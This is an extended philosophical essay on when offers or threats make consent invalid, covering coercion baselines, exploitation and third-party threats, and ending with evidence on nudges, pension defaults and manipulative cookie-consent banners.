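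Lawrence Alexander argued in 1983 that Zimmerman's account doesn't separate coercive offers from others. According to Anderson's encyclopedia entry *Coercive Wage Offers*, Alexander objected that capitalists could give all their capital to their workers, who would prefer that. By keeping it, they "prevent" a feasible and better starting point, so the account makes practically every wage offer coercive. Zimmerman's distinction between preventing and merely not giving is meant to answer this objection, but it is hard to apply to property. When workers and their supporters tried to buy a Youngstown, Ohio, steelworks that its owner was shutting down, they found capital markets closed to them. Zimmerman left open whether this was prevention or a refusal to help.

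His own penicillin cases have the same problem. The dealer whose competitors' stock was destroyed by accident presumably keeps his supply locked up and would call the police if the patient broke in. He is physically preventing the patient from having penicillin. Saying that he is merely not giving it away assumes that the penicillin is his, which is a judgment about rights.

An editor of the journal that published Zimmerman's article suggested a pair of cases that supports the same conclusion. In the first, a man steals a car that its owner needs to earn a living, then offers to give it back if the owner performs a disagreeable task. In the second, the person who needs the car had stolen it from a man who has many, and after some years the rightful owner takes it back and makes the same offer. Zimmerman was unsure about the second case, and said that if his theory was otherwise sound, we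 might have to give up a few intuitions. It seems clear, though, that the rightful owner is offering the thief a car in return for a chore and is not coercing him.

Zimmerman was right to ask who closed off the alternatives, but we can't judge the resulting consent without also asking whether that person was entitled to do so. This brings back some of the disagreement he hoped to avoid. His question is still useful because Wertheimer's test focuses on what the proposer will do if the recipient refuses, which makes it easy to forget what the proposer did beforehand. Anyone who looked only at the kidnapper's job offer would see a stranger promising food and miss the kidnapping that made the recipient need it.

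One reply is that the coercion lies in the earlier prevention, not in the offer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes this view of Zimmerman's cases, and suggests that his dispute with people who say that only threats coerce "may be more verbal than real". The choice of description makes little difference to whether the consent is valid, because the kidnapper can't rely on the man's signature either way. It matters more for the remedy. If the coercion is in the offer, one might try to correct it by raising the wage, but if it is in the kidnapping, the man needs a way home however well he is paid.

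### Pressure and bargaining power

Other philosophers focus less on what caused the recipient's predicament and more on how much it constrains her. Joel Feinberg, in *Harm to Self* (1986), described a coercer as someone who has intervened in another person's "option-network" and gained control of its switches. On this account, a coercer can remove a combination of options while leaving each one available. A robber, for example, leaves his victim able to keep her purse or her safety, but no longer both.

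In Feinberg's example, a lecherous millionaire offers to pay for the treatment that would save a poor woman's child, but only if she has sex with him. Feinberg held that this coerces her, since she "has no choice" except to comply or suffer an unacceptable consequence. Kiener points out that Feinberg, unlike Zimmerman, does not require the millionaire to have had any control over her situation. The millionaire did not make the child ill or the family poor. He only added an option, which she herself considers better than having none.

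Feinberg judged a proposal by how much pressure it puts on a person's will, which he measured by how bad the alternatives seem to her. This explains why the millionaire's proposal is so disturbing. But it also means, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, that an extremely tempting offer could coerce, and so could a threat to pat someone on the back if she were terrified of it. Pressure alone can't explain why a patient's consent to life-saving surgery is valid. She may be under more pressure than anyone, but her surgeon did not create it and is not using it to get something unconnected with her treatment.

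In a 1988–89 article, Joan McGregor proposed dropping the baseline and measuring bargaining power instead. The stronger party coerces the weaker if she depends on him (for instance, because nobody else will deal with her), he can influence whether some serious evil befalls her, and he takes advantage of this. On this view, it doesn't matter how he came to be stronger, so the dealer coerces his patient whether he cornered the penicillin market himself or an accident left him the only seller.

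McGregor's test fits the complaints people make about monopolies, which are seldom about how the monopolies arose. But "takes advantage" is hard to define. The only surgeon within reach of a remote village has enormous bargaining power over every patient, yet she doesn't coerce them by charging her usual fee. Distinguishing her from the dealer requires some idea of a fair price, and whether a price is unfair is normally a question for a theory of exploitation.

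### Coercion as a wrong and as a harm

Garnett's explanation for why careful people have disagreed for decades about whether an offer can coerce is that they may be using the word in two senses. In one sense, coercion is a wrong, which implies that the coercer acted impermissibly or that nobody may hold the victim to the agreement. For this sense he accepts an account like Wertheimer's, in which rights are essential. In the other sense, coercion is something bad in a person's life, acting under somebody else's will, which people can suffer even when nobody has violated their rights.

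He defines this second idea exactly. In doing something, a person is subject to another's will if three conditions hold:

1. She does it because she believes that it is her only means of avoiding something unacceptably bad.
2. The other person has successfully acted to get her to do it, by helping to make her belief true or, if it is false, by helping to make her believe it.
3. The other person is not acting only for reasons that also move her.

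The third condition is meant to exclude kindness. If a friend gives a painkiller to someone in agony, intending him to take it, the friend has helped to make taking it the sufferer's only way out. But both want the pain to stop, so their wills coincide. If the friend also wants to test a new drug, and the sufferer does not care about the test, the sufferer is subject to the friend's will in that respect.

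Garnett shows that the wrong and the harm can occur separately. In one case, a man in extreme poverty sells a kidney for $1,000, far below the market price, to a buyer who is not responsible for his poverty. The buyer owes him nothing and makes no threat, so the man is not coerced in the sense that would invalidate the sale. But he still gives up a kidney because somebody else wants it and he sees no other way to survive. In another case, a corrupt customs official tells a very rich traveller to pay a $100 bribe or lose a necktie that would cost $110 to replace. The official wrongs the traveller by threatening to violate his property rights, but the traveller could easily refuse on principle, so he does not come under the official's will.

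Coercion in either sense may even give a person more options. Garnett imagines a prisoner who has spent most of her life in jail and is terrified of leaving. The warden says he will have her released at once unless she informs on other prisoners. If she gives in, he has coerced her with the prospect of far more options than she has ever had. He takes away the one combination she wants, which is to stay in jail without informing.

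Millum and Garnett's *How Payment for Research Participation Can Be Coercive* (2019) applies the distinction to medical research. Many members of ethics committees believe that paying volunteers can coerce them, but most philosophers reply that payment is an offer and that only threats coerce. Millum and Garnett say that payment does not normally undermine consent, but that it sometimes subjects a volunteer to the researcher's will. So the committees are worried about a real harm, and the philosophers are right that the volunteer's consent is usually valid. This seems the best available account of why people hesitate over such cases, and it implies that someone can give valid consent and still have reason to resent the position in which she gave it.

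Kiener (2019), in *Consent, Threats, and Offers*, argues that the distinction doesn't reliably show whose consent is valid. A clinical investigator, Roger, knows that Peter has committed drug crimes and threatens to report him unless he enrols in a trial. Reporting Peter would not violate his rights, so on Millum and Garnett's standard analysis Roger does not undermine his consent. But Peter's consent is plainly invalid. Roger is using a power that exists for bringing crimes to light to get something unrelated to that purpose.

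Kiener then changes the story so that it contains no threat. The police have already received an allegation and will investigate. Roger, who had no part in this, can destroy a critical piece of evidence and offers to do so if Peter enrols. Kiener says Peter's consent is still invalid, and concludes that neither the two kinds of coercion nor the distinction between threats and offers can settle the question.

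The blackmail case succeeds against the moral baseline. A defender of the baseline can accommodate it by adding, as some do, that a proposal is also illegitimate when it attaches a lawful act to an improper demand, but this does not follow from the original test. The rescue case is less persuasive because destroying evidence is a crime, which makes the bargain suspect whether or not Peter consents freely. If Roger had instead offered to pay for an excellent lawyer, it would be much less obvious that Peter's consent was invalid. Kiener also supports his verdict with an English legal test of whether reasonable people would consider "the threat" a proper means of reinforcing the demand, but by Kiener's own account Roger makes no threat in this version.

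### Freedom again, and markets

In the PhilPeople abstract of his article *Freedom first* (2025), Pascal Brixel argues that coercion is wrong fundamentally because it threatens another person's freedom, an older idea that he is trying to revive. He observes that the dominant theories instead explain its wrongness by some other wrong, such as a proposal to violate rights. His argument is close to Zimmerman's complaint about moral baselines.

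Brixel (2020) sets out a detailed theory of that freedom in his earlier dissertation, *Freedom*. He argues that people do something freely only if they do it for its own sake. On this view, a coerced person acts unfreely because she acts only to escape a penalty. A spot-welder who pushes the button on his welding gun more than 12,000 times a shift only for the pay is unfree in the same way, even if he could find other work. Brixel accepts this consequence and thinks it counts against market societies. Whatever its merits as an account of work, the theory would be a poor test of consent, because hardly anyone signs a lease for its own sake. By that test, the tenant's signature would be no freer if the landlord had offered her the old rent.

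Zwolinski's *Are markets coercive?* (2026) takes up a still broader claim, made by the American lawyer Robert Hale in 1923. Property is a right to exclude people, and the state enforces it. Hale inferred that a factory owner who withholds the use of his factory coerces workers, and that workers who withhold their labour coerce him. Zwolinski objects that the same reasoning applies to people's bodies. In *Are Markets Coercive?*, a post introducing the article, he says that someone who refuses to donate a kidney would be coercing the dying patient who needs it. If everyone coerces everyone, calling an arrangement coercive is no criticism of it.

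Zwolinski proposes to identify coercion as a plain fact, the restriction of someone's options by another person's institutionally backed power, and then to ask how much it matters. He avoids defining coercion by rights because that would make voluntary exchange non-coercive before anyone had examined it. How much coercion matters depends on how important the lost options are, what alternatives remain, and how direct the compulsion is. A company town with one employer, subsistence wages and dangerous work does badly on all three. A labour market with many employers and unemployment insurance still restricts people's options, but much less seriously.

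A scale is a sensible way to compare institutions, and it fits how the tenant's position gradually worsens as flats become scarcer. But consent is normally either valid or not, at least for a given act, and Zwolinski's three factors don't establish where an agreement becomes invalid. They are more useful for deciding which agreements to examine closely.

### A test, and where the accounts disagree

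For someone who has to judge an actual agreement, these arguments suggest the following order:

1. Describe what will happen if the person refuses. Compare it with what would have happened without the proposal, and separately with what she is entitled to.
2. If refusing would leave her worse off than she is entitled to be, and she has no reasonable alternative, treat her consent as invalid.
3. If refusing would leave her worse off than she could have predicted, but no worse off than she is entitled to be, ask whether the proposer is using his power for something connected with it. A butcher may use his right to set prices when he bargains over meat. A researcher may not use his knowledge of a crime to recruit volunteers.
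4. If refusing would leave her no worse off by either comparison, ask whether the proposer had already closed off something better. It must be something feasible that she strongly prefers and that she would have had if he had not acted to prevent it.
5. If he had, ask whether he was entitled to close it off. If he wasn't, and her remaining alternatives are unacceptable, he can't rely on her consent.

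If the proposer closed off nothing, he has not coerced her on this test, though he may still be exploiting her.

Suppose the tenant has no right to renew at £1,050 and could find another flat without great hardship. The landlord has then withdrawn an offer he was entitled to withdraw, and her consent to the new lease is valid. If instead he writes that she must sign or leave by Friday, even though the law lets her stay on the old terms while they negotiate, he is threatening to take away something she is entitled to. If she would also have nowhere to go on Friday, her signature doesn't bind her.

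The rival accounts often give the same verdict, as in the slave owner's case, but they differ on the other cases. Some of the verdicts below come from applying an account to a case its author did not discuss.

| Case | Worse off than entitled to be, with no reasonable alternative (Wertheimer) | Proposer prevented something better (Zimmerman) | Superior bargaining power (McGregor) | Subjection to another's will (Garnett) |
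|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slave owner | Coerces | Coerces | Coerces | Coerces |
| Dealer who cornered the penicillin market | Only if the patient was entitled to better terms | Coerces | Coerces | Coerces |
| Dealer with the only surviving penicillin | Only if the patient was entitled to better terms | Does not | Coerces | Coerces |
| Millionaire | Only if he has a duty to pay for the treatment | Does not | Coerces | Coerces |
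| Customs official | Probably not, since the traveller can refuse | Only if the threshold is very low | Does not | Does not |

The verdicts in the last column concern a harm and don't imply that the consent is invalid. The customs official is an awkward case for anyone who thinks only coercion can undo a payment. Garnett says the official coerces the traveller in the sense that matters for getting the money back, because he threatened to violate the traveller's rights. A strict reading of Wertheimer's second condition suggests that he doesn't, because losing a necktie is bearable. The traveller should get his $100 back on either view, because the official had no right to demand it.

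The first two accounts give different verdicts on the superintendent. Suppose a single voter has to approve the budget, and closing the schools would be a disaster for her. He then removed a feasible fallback that she strongly preferred in order to get her vote, so his proposal is coercive under Zimmerman's conditions. On Wertheimer's test, it is coercive only if she was entitled to a budget that kept the schools open, because the superintendent used only lobbying, which is legal. Anyone who claims that her consent is invalid has to argue either that she had such a right or that an official may not use his position to worsen the alternatives to his own proposals. A rule against worsening the alternatives is easier to defend for a public official, who holds his powers on the voters' behalf, than for a landlord.

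## When the offering party did not narrow the options

A woman falls off a pier and can't swim. A stranger rowing past, who had nothing to do with her fall, offers to pull her out if she promises him her life savings. She promises, and he pulls her out.

The stranger did not take away any of her options, unlike the man who removed the life jacket from his acquaintance's boat. Whether he coerces her depends on whether he is permitted to row on without helping. Ferguson (2024), in *Exploitation's grounding problem*, treats such bargains as coercive, on the plausible assumption that the rescuer is obliged to help. On that assumption, the stranger is threatening to withhold help he owes her, and her promise doesn't bind her. Many libertarians deny that he owes her help, but on the more common view that he does, this standard example of exploiting bad luck is really an example of coercion.

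Ferguson argues that rowing past a drowning woman in silence is worse than demanding her savings for a rescue, because the stranger who makes the demand only threatens to let her drown, while the one who rows past does it. A bargainer can therefore act wrongly and still act better than someone who offers nothing. The problem is harder when offering nothing would not have been wrong.

### Unfair advantage

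Landlords, employers and shops rarely have a duty to rescue anyone. When they gain from options that bad luck or someone else narrowed, critics usually accuse them of exploitation, or taking unfair advantage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* gives the example of a seller who charges a hiker lost in the desert $1,000 for a bottle of water. Suppose a fair price would be $20. The hiker is far better off than if she had gone without the water, but she has paid $980 more than the fair price.

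The entry also distinguishes those who create a vulnerability from those who gain from it. A social system may leave a group of people with poor options, but usually a particular employer pays them less because of it. In *A Theory of Wrongful Exploitation*, Valdman (2009) argues that familiar rules against harm and coercion, and the duty to rescue, can't fully explain why such conduct is wrong when it is, so something else must. Some philosophers doubt that there is any further explanation.

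### The nonworseness claim

Muñoz, in *Exploitation and Effective Altruism*, sets out the problem with an example from Joe Horton. Bob needs $1,000 for a procedure that will save his eyesight. A sweatshop owner offers him the money in return for 100 days' work, seven days a week and 16 hours a day, with no breaks. That comes to 62.5 cents an hour, and Bob would leap at it. Each of these claims about the case seems true:

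- It is wrong to offer Bob the $1,000 on these terms.
- It is permissible for the owner to keep his $1,000 and offer nothing.
- If one act is wrong and another is permissible, a person ought to do the permissible one rather than the wrong one.
- It is not true that the owner ought to keep his money rather than make the offer.

They can't all be true, because the first three imply that the owner ought to leave Bob to lose his sight. Defenders of the *nonworseness claim* conclude that the offer isn't wrong, since they hold that a deal can't be morally worse than no deal if it is voluntary, benefits both sides and harms nobody else. Kates (2022), in *Sweatshops, Exploitation, and the Nonworseness Claim*, illustrates the claim's appeal with two electronics firms. Many people condemn the firm that pays market wages in Chinese sweatshops but praise the one that keeps production in automated Californian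 factories, though the second does nothing for poor workers abroad.

Horton denies that the owner may keep his money. Bob's 1,600 hours are worth far more to him than $1,000, so the owner could shorten the hours and improve the conditions until he only broke even. That would spare Bob a serious harm without making anyone worse off, and Horton thinks such rescues are obligatory. On his view, offering nothing is therefore wrong too, and the four claims no longer conflict. His reply has the unwelcome implication that a firm also wrongs desperate people if it could hire them without losing money but doesn't. Muñoz objects that a break-even deal may not exist. If the law or the market left the owner with only three choices (keep the money, give it away or hire Bob on the bad terms), the four claims would conflict again.

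Muñoz instead rejects the principle that permissible acts are always preferable to wrong ones. In one example, a rescuer can save two children from a collapsing building by letting it crush both her arms, or save only one of them and suffer the same injury. She may save neither, since she doesn't have to give up her arms. Saving only one is wrong, because she could save the other without further injury, yet it is hardly worse than saving none. According to Muñoz, the rescuer has a *prerogative* to avoid the injury, which justifies saving neither child without making that choice any better. An act is required only if the reasons for it outweigh the combined reasons and prerogatives for each alternative.

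This is convincing about the children, but saving one child requires as great a sacrifice as saving two, whereas hiring Bob on bad terms costs the owner much less than giving him the money. The reply therefore also needs the premise that a prerogative to keep one's money isn't a prerogative to profit from somebody's desperation. Most people would accept that premise, but a defender of the nonworseness claim will want an argument for it.

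Kates tries to supply an argument by asking where the gains come from. If A bakes a cake alone, he may give B as small a slice as he likes. If A has the oven and the ingredients but needs B to do the baking, he may choose a different baker, but once they have made the cake together, it belongs to both of them and A can't decide B's share. Kates thinks that employers and workers are in this position, and that defenders of the nonworseness claim wrongly write about wages as if they were gifts. This is the best explanation of why a right to refuse a deal doesn't include a right to dictate its terms. But it doesn't establish how big a fair share is, and it doesn't cover the hiker, who didn't produce anything with the man who sold her water.

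Ferguson accepts that unfair terms are wrong unless something overrides the wrong, but argues that valid consent overrides it. He once considered selling a neighbour an old smartwatch for $20, though it was worth about $75, and in the end gave it to her. If he could rightly accept $75 or nothing, it would be strange if he couldn't accept $20, and he thinks the same applies to people's labour. On his view, an unfair wage wrongs a worker only if fraud, pressure or coercion has made her consent invalid.

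The comparison with the watch is of limited help because Ferguson could have had $75 and chose to forgo it, while Bob had no fair wage to forgo. Ferguson thinks this difference matters only if the owner had a duty to hire Bob. But it is much easier to believe that someone has waived a claim to fair terms if she could have insisted on them and still had a deal. The watch example shows that people can waive fairness, but not that everyone who accepts a low wage has done so.

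Even if the owner wrongs Bob, it doesn't follow that anyone else should stop them. Faraci (2019), in *Wage Exploitation and the Nonworseness Claim*, defends this combination of claims as the "Reasonable View". It fits Enoch's earlier warning about taking away the best of someone's bad options.

### When someone else makes the threat

A third party's threat may also narrow someone's options. *Contrastive Consent and Third-Party Coercion* (Enoch, 2024) compares three payments. In the first, a man pays a thug who would otherwise beat him up. In the second, the thug orders him to pay a bystander who knows nothing about the threat. In the third, the man hires a bodyguard to protect him from the thug. The thug's threat causes all three payments, and the thug plainly has no right to the money he receives. But the bodyguard has earned his fee, and the bystander's position seems closer to the bodyguard's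 than to the thug's. If coercion invalidates consent, it is puzzling that it should matter who receives the consent.

Millum (2013), in *Consent Under Pressure*, holds that consent given under threat can be invalid even if the person receiving it didn't make the threat. He argues that consent is valid only if the person with authority over a decision makes it herself, and that a serious and illegitimate threat gives the coercer control of the victim's decision. In one of his examples, a coercer forces a woman to give $500 to a man who suspects nothing and puts the cash in his mattress. When she escapes and asks for it back, Millum says the man ought to return it because her consent was never valid. Like Wertheimer, Millum makes exceptions for trivial threats and legitimate ones.

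But Millum thinks the other party may sometimes act on invalid consent. Suppose the coercer will beat the woman unless she gets a tattoo. She explains this to the tattooist, who has no other way to protect her, and tells him she wants him to go ahead. He may do so, and perhaps he should. According to Millum, someone who knows about the threat may act on the consent if and only if this is a *reasonable joint decision*, one that both people would reach if each took the other's point of view as seriously as their own.

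Enoch doubts that the coercer takes over the decision. A man who pays a thug may later be proud of having chosen the safest way out, and people are proud only of what they have done themselves. Enoch argues instead that consent is always *contrastive*, meaning that a person agrees to one thing rather than another. The man consented to paying rather than being beaten, but not to paying rather than keeping his money and being left alone. Whether the payment is valid depends on which contrast matters, and that depends on which options he was entitled to, and against whom.

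Suppose a man hires a bodyguard because a thug has threatened him. He was entitled to be left alone by the thug, so the thug can't rely on his consent. He had no such claim against the bodyguard, who may treat the threat as part of the circumstances, much as he could if the danger were a flood. If the client sues the thug for the bodyguard's fee, the thug can't reply that the client agreed to pay it.

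The bystander's position changes if he learns of the threat. If he can easily take the money, hold it until the danger has passed and give it back, he owes it to the man to do so, and the man never agreed to let him keep the money rather than look after it. The same reasoning applies to the rival factory owner on Zimmerman's island, if he knows about the kidnapping and could easily take the man home. A bystander or bodyguard who is working with the thug can't rely on the consent at all. Enoch agrees with Millum that the man with the cash in his mattress should return it, but for a different reason. Enoch compares this man to someone who innocently keeps money he has found and then discovers whose it was.

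Bajaj and Tomlin (2023) argue in *Consenting Under Coercion* that consent given under severe coercion can be *partially valid*, rather than simply valid or invalid. Fully valid consent removes the other person's duty, such as the duty not to tattoo someone, while partially valid consent only weakens it. The other person then needs a reason to go ahead that is strong enough to outweigh what is left of the duty. The tattooist has such a reason because the tattoo prevents a beating, though it would not have been enough without the woman's consent.

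Since some of the duty remains, the tattooist wrongs her even though he acts permissibly and for her benefit. Bajaj and Tomlin support this odd-sounding claim with a good parallel. A man promises a friend who is going abroad that he won't worry her parents, whatever he hears. He then learns that she is in serious danger and that her parents could help. He should tell them, but in doing so he breaks his promise to her.

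Bajaj and Tomlin's account gives a stranger result when a bully will smash a woman's vase unless a bystander smashes her teapot, and she doesn't care which she loses. On their account, the bystander may smash the teapot if she asks him to, because her request gives him a reason. If she only says that he can smash it if he wants to, he has no compelling reason and shouldn't. They accept this result but acknowledge that intuitions about it will vary.

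### One case under the three accounts

Millum also describes a case in which a coercer will beat a woman unless she sells her bike for $100 and gives him the money. The buyer knows this. He is moving to a new city, needs a bike to get to work, and couldn't afford one if he gave $100 away. The woman would most like the buyer to give her the money, but would rather sell the bike than be beaten. The buyer would most like to buy the bike, but would rather make no deal than give the money away. Millum rules out the beating because it is too bad for her and the gift because it is too costly for him, which leaves the sale as the reasonable joint decision.

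Neither Enoch nor Bajaj and Tomlin discuss the bike, but their accounts seem to have the following implications.

| Question | Millum | Enoch | Bajaj and Tomlin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is her consent valid? | No | Yes, unless he owed her a better option | Partially |
| May he buy the bike? | Yes | Yes | Yes, because the sale prevents a beating |
| Does he wrong her by buying it? | No, only the coercer does | No | Yes, but permissibly |
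| May he buy it if he can easily spare $100? | No | No, if she is entitled to that help from him | Probably not, because she no longer needs to sell |

Under all three accounts, he also must not take the bike if the coercer only wants to see a signed agreement, because he can protect her by signing and leaving the bike.

They differ more about what happens afterwards. Suppose the coercer goes to prison and the woman comes back with $100, asking for her bike. Millum's reasoning about the mattress suggests the bike was never fully the buyer's. Enoch would say it was, and that any duty to return it must come from something else. On Bajaj and Tomlin's account, the buyer wronged her and should regret it, which is some reason to agree to her request.

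Enoch's account seems best for money and goods, where people need to know who owns what. Bajaj and Tomlin's is better for the tattoo, since it would be insulting to tell the woman that she had consented to it in the ordinary way. But their account is hard to extend to the bodyguard, who surely doesn't wrong his client by sending a bill. They could answer that the thug didn't coerce that agreement, because he never demanded that anyone hire a bodyguard. Millum's rule is the most practical of the three, because it gives the buyer a question to ask himself. But it also raises the nonworseness puzzle again. Millum leaves open whether a person who could easily help may walk away. If he may, a rich buyer may let the woman be beaten but may not prevent the beating by buying the bike.

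### Does injustice make most consent suspect?

Enoch wants an account of this kind partly because hardly anyone consents under perfectly just conditions. If any injustice behind a choice counted as third-party coercion, almost all real consent would be in doubt. A woman whose employer underpays her couldn't validly buy a loaf of bread, since she would have bought something better on a fair wage. Contrastive consent avoids this result, because the baker isn't the person who owes her the wage. Millum's account and the partial validity account largely avoid it too, since they deal with serious threats, and most injustice doesn't involve threatening someone into agreeing to something.

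It is less clear that Enoch can avoid the worry altogether. The bystander lost the right to keep the money because he knew about the threat and could easily have undone its effect. Many people who buy cheap clothes also know roughly how the workers who make them live. Enoch says that some sweatshop workers validly consent to having their jobs rather than being unemployed, but not to having them rather than living in a more just world economy. Whether a customer may rely on that consent depends partly on whether the workers have a right against *him* to something better. He is less able to "hide behind their consent" the more he works in league with the system.

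The suspicion is therefore a matter of degree, which seems right. An ordinary shopper can do little about wages abroad, while a company that lobbies against a minimum wage has itself helped to narrow the workers' options. The hard cases lie in between, such as a company that did nothing to cause the poverty but knows about it, gains from it and could pay more. On Enoch's account, the question is what this company owes its workers, but the account can't provide the answer. He acknowledges that philosophers have asked about prior entitlements since Nozick, and claims only to have given the question a better structure.

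### Void, unfair or somebody else's duty

A party that gains from options it did not narrow may be in any of three positions, and each calls for a different remedy:

- **The consent is void.** The party owed the other person the better option, or was in league with whoever took it away. The woman who promised her savings to the stranger in the boat can refuse to pay.
- **The consent is valid but the terms are unfair.** The sweatshop owner didn't have to hire Bob, but if Kates is right he owed him a fair share of what they produced. Bob should get more pay. Cancelling the deal would cost him his sight.
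- **The consent is valid, and the duty to widen the options falls on someone else.** The bodyguard keeps his fee, and his client can recover the cost from the thug.

When an agreement is unfair, someone outside it may also have a duty to the weaker party. For example, Bob's employer may owe him better pay and his government may owe him the eye operation.

In *Just Bargains*, Gauthier argues against treating such background conditions as fixed. He compares a patient who must lose a gangrenous leg or die with the mother to whom Feinberg's millionaire offers treatment for her child in return for sex. The patient would rather live and keep both legs, but her illness makes that impossible. The mother would rather have the treatment with no conditions, but a public decision about who pays for medicine prevents that. Forbidding surgeons to offer amputations would help nobody, but forbidding offers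 like the millionaire's might prevent a market that would make poor women worse off. Gauthier cites Norman Daniels's similar argument that extra pay for dangerous work tends, over time, to increase the inequalities that made people accept the danger.

Alan Wertheimer, whom Gauthier is criticising, accepted that there is a case for banning exploitative deals if allowing them reduces the pressure to remove the injustice behind them. Whether it does is an empirical question, and the answer probably varies between markets. A ban for this reason doesn't imply that anyone's consent was invalid. If the tenant's rent has risen because her city refuses to allow new flats, she has still validly agreed to pay £1,150. Her complaint is against the city, unless her landlord lobbied for the refusal.

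## When every option stays open: defaults, order and effort

Suppose the landlord does offer the tenant another year at the old rent of £1,050. He prints the two-year lease at £1,150 on the front of the form, with its box already ticked, and puts the one-year option on the back. She can turn the page over and tick that box instead. If she signs the two-year lease, he has influenced her only through choice architecture, the way the options are presented.

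Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein made this kind of influence famous in *Nudge* (2008). They define a nudge as a feature of the choice architecture that predictably changes what people do without forbidding any option or significantly changing their economic incentives. A cafeteria that sells more apples by putting them at eye level is nudging its customers. Thaler and Sunstein wanted to help people make better decisions, but the landlord could use the same defence, that he had to arrange the leases somehow and didn't take any of them away.

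### Unavoidable influence and the designer's purpose

The landlord has to print one of the leases first, but he could have chosen a different order. He didn't have to tick a box for her or use the back of the form, so the argument that his choices were unavoidable applies to only part of what he did.

Schmidt and Engelen (2020), in *The ethics of nudging*, discuss Hausman and Welch's distinction between arrangements that come about by accident and those that somebody designs. They accept that deliberate design raises worries about manipulation and abuse of power that accidents don't. But they point out that companies also design much of the choice architecture people encounter, so a government that refuses to nudge may leave people to be steered by companies instead. This is a good argument for some public nudges, but it doesn't justify the way companies steer people.

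Nys and Engelen (2022), in *Commercial Online Choice Architecture*, argue that whether a design is manipulative depends partly on the designer's purpose. They say manipulation requires someone who intends to steer another person towards the manipulator's own ends, usually without letting that person see how. A company that invests heavily in steering its users may be manipulating them, but a pub owner who happens to put the lager at eye level is not. An influence can bypass reason without being manipulative, as when one person's yawn makes another person yawn. People also make many respectable decisions on a hunch, including whom to marry.

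A profit motive alone can't make an arrangement wrong, since a greengrocer who puts strawberries at the front of the shop hopes to sell more of them. The designer's purpose matters more when the other person relies on the designer's judgment. Parmer (2023), in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, imagines a surgeon who wants a patient to agree to an operation for throat cancer. She can tell him that four out of five patients are free of cancer for at least five years, or that one in five still has it. She has to phrase the figure somehow, and she considers the first version because she thinks he will worry too much about the recovery. If she chose it because the hospital paid her for each operation, her words would be just as true, but the patient would be wrong to treat her emphasis as a guide to his own interests.

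Parmer argues that people can reason well while someone is nudging them. For example, a default works on people who follow the sensible rule of leaving things as they are when they don't know enough to make an informed decision. A designer can then use their good sense for the designer's own ends. So the fact that options must be arranged somehow doesn't excuse a designer who picks an arrangement because it will lead people to agree to something they would otherwise turn down.

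### Pensions and the average nudge

Some of the best-known evidence about defaults comes from 401(k) plans, the retirement accounts that many American employers offer. Employees traditionally had to sign up, but under automatic enrolment the company signs them up unless they opt out. In *For Better or for Worse*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2001) studied several years of records from three large firms that made this change. Participation exceeded 85% at all three. About 80% of participants initially accepted both the default savings rate (2% or 3% of pay) and the default fund, and half still had both after three years.

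The default changed what these employees chose. At one company, very few of those hired before automatic enrolment had picked the combination that later became the default. Inertia seems to explain part of the change, but many employees also took the default as the company's advice on how to invest. That advice was not especially good. Choi and colleagues found that, on average, the low savings rate and cautious fund roughly cancelled out the gains from higher participation, although people who would have saved least saved more.

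Not every nudge is this powerful. According to Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026), a 2022 analysis by Mertens and colleagues combined 447 results from 212 publications and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations, which is small to medium. But journals are more likely to publish experiments that find an effect. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues corrected for this in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (2022), and the average fell to 0.04, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.14. They found strong evidence that nudges that provide information have no average effect. For nudges that change the structure of the decision, including defaults, the estimate was 0.12 and the evidence was inconclusive.

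DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to scale*, avoided much of the publication problem by obtaining all 126 trials that two large American "nudge units" had run. The trials covered more than 23 million people. The average nudge raised take-up of whatever it promoted by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in trials published in academic journals. Selective publication, made worse by small samples, explained about 70% of the gap. Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026) corrected for the same bias in research on climate-related behaviour and found no evidence that interventions without financial incentives are effective.

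Averages like these combine very different things. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, used the 0.43 figure to illustrate why such an average means little. Maier and colleagues found evidence that effects varied in every category except finance, so some nudges may work even where the average is close to zero. In finance, their corrected average was zero and they found no evidence of such variation, which is hard to reconcile with the pension records. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, stress that policymakers need to understand when nudges can help. Someone who complains that an arrangement produced her consent therefore needs evidence about that kind of arrangement, because calling it a nudge doesn't show that it had any effect.

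### Banners that ask for consent

There is a lot of evidence of this kind about cookie banners, which ask website visitors to let the site and its advertising partners track them. Banners are a purer case than pensions. An employer can defend automatic enrolment by showing that it helps employees, but a banner exists to obtain permission, and the company that wants the permission usually designs the banner.

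*Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues, 2020) examined consent banners on 680 popular British websites. Half had no button for rejecting all tracking, and only 12.6% made rejecting as easy as accepting. More than half had optional boxes already ticked. The typical site that listed its tracking partners named 315, and reading the average site's descriptions would have taken about 32 minutes.

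They then tested the effect of the layout on 40 people in the United States by showing them experimental banners during their normal browsing. Removing the "reject all" button from the first screen raised acceptance by 22 to 23 percentage points. The option was still available on a later screen, but in 93% of cases people never went past the first. Listing the purposes of the tracking or the companies involved on the first screen lowered acceptance by 8 to 20 points. Most participants were young and well educated, and many joined through a computer science department, so they probably understood the banners better than most people would.

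A much larger experiment found a smaller effect on acceptance. Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025), in *Designing Consent*, randomly assigned six layouts to 563 American users, first on 20 websites that the researchers selected and then during a week of ordinary browsing. Where possible, their software carried out each choice on the real website. With all the options on the first screen, 65% of users accepted all cookies on the selected sites and 24% rejected them. The layout changed these figures as follows:

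| Change to the banner | Accept all, selected sites | Accept all, ordinary browsing |
|---|---|---|
| "Reject" moved behind a settings button | +8.3 points | +5.4 points |
| "Accept" moved behind a settings button | −46.4 points | −42.7 points |
| "Accept" placed at the top | +2.0 points (could be chance) | +3.8 points |
| "Accept" at the top and the other buttons greyed out | +3.5 points | +3.1 points |

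The two experiments' results differ less than they appear to. Hiding the reject button in the larger one cut rejections by 17.8 points, but many of the people who would have rejected closed the banner or accepted only some cookies instead. In the smaller experiment, nearly everyone either accepted or rejected, so fewer rejections meant more acceptances. Neither experiment can fully account for habit. *Using Salient Object Detection to Identify Manipulative Cookie Banners that Circumvent GDPR* (2025) cites a warning that people have become so used to clicking "accept" that acceptance rates are a less meaningful measure of a design's effect.

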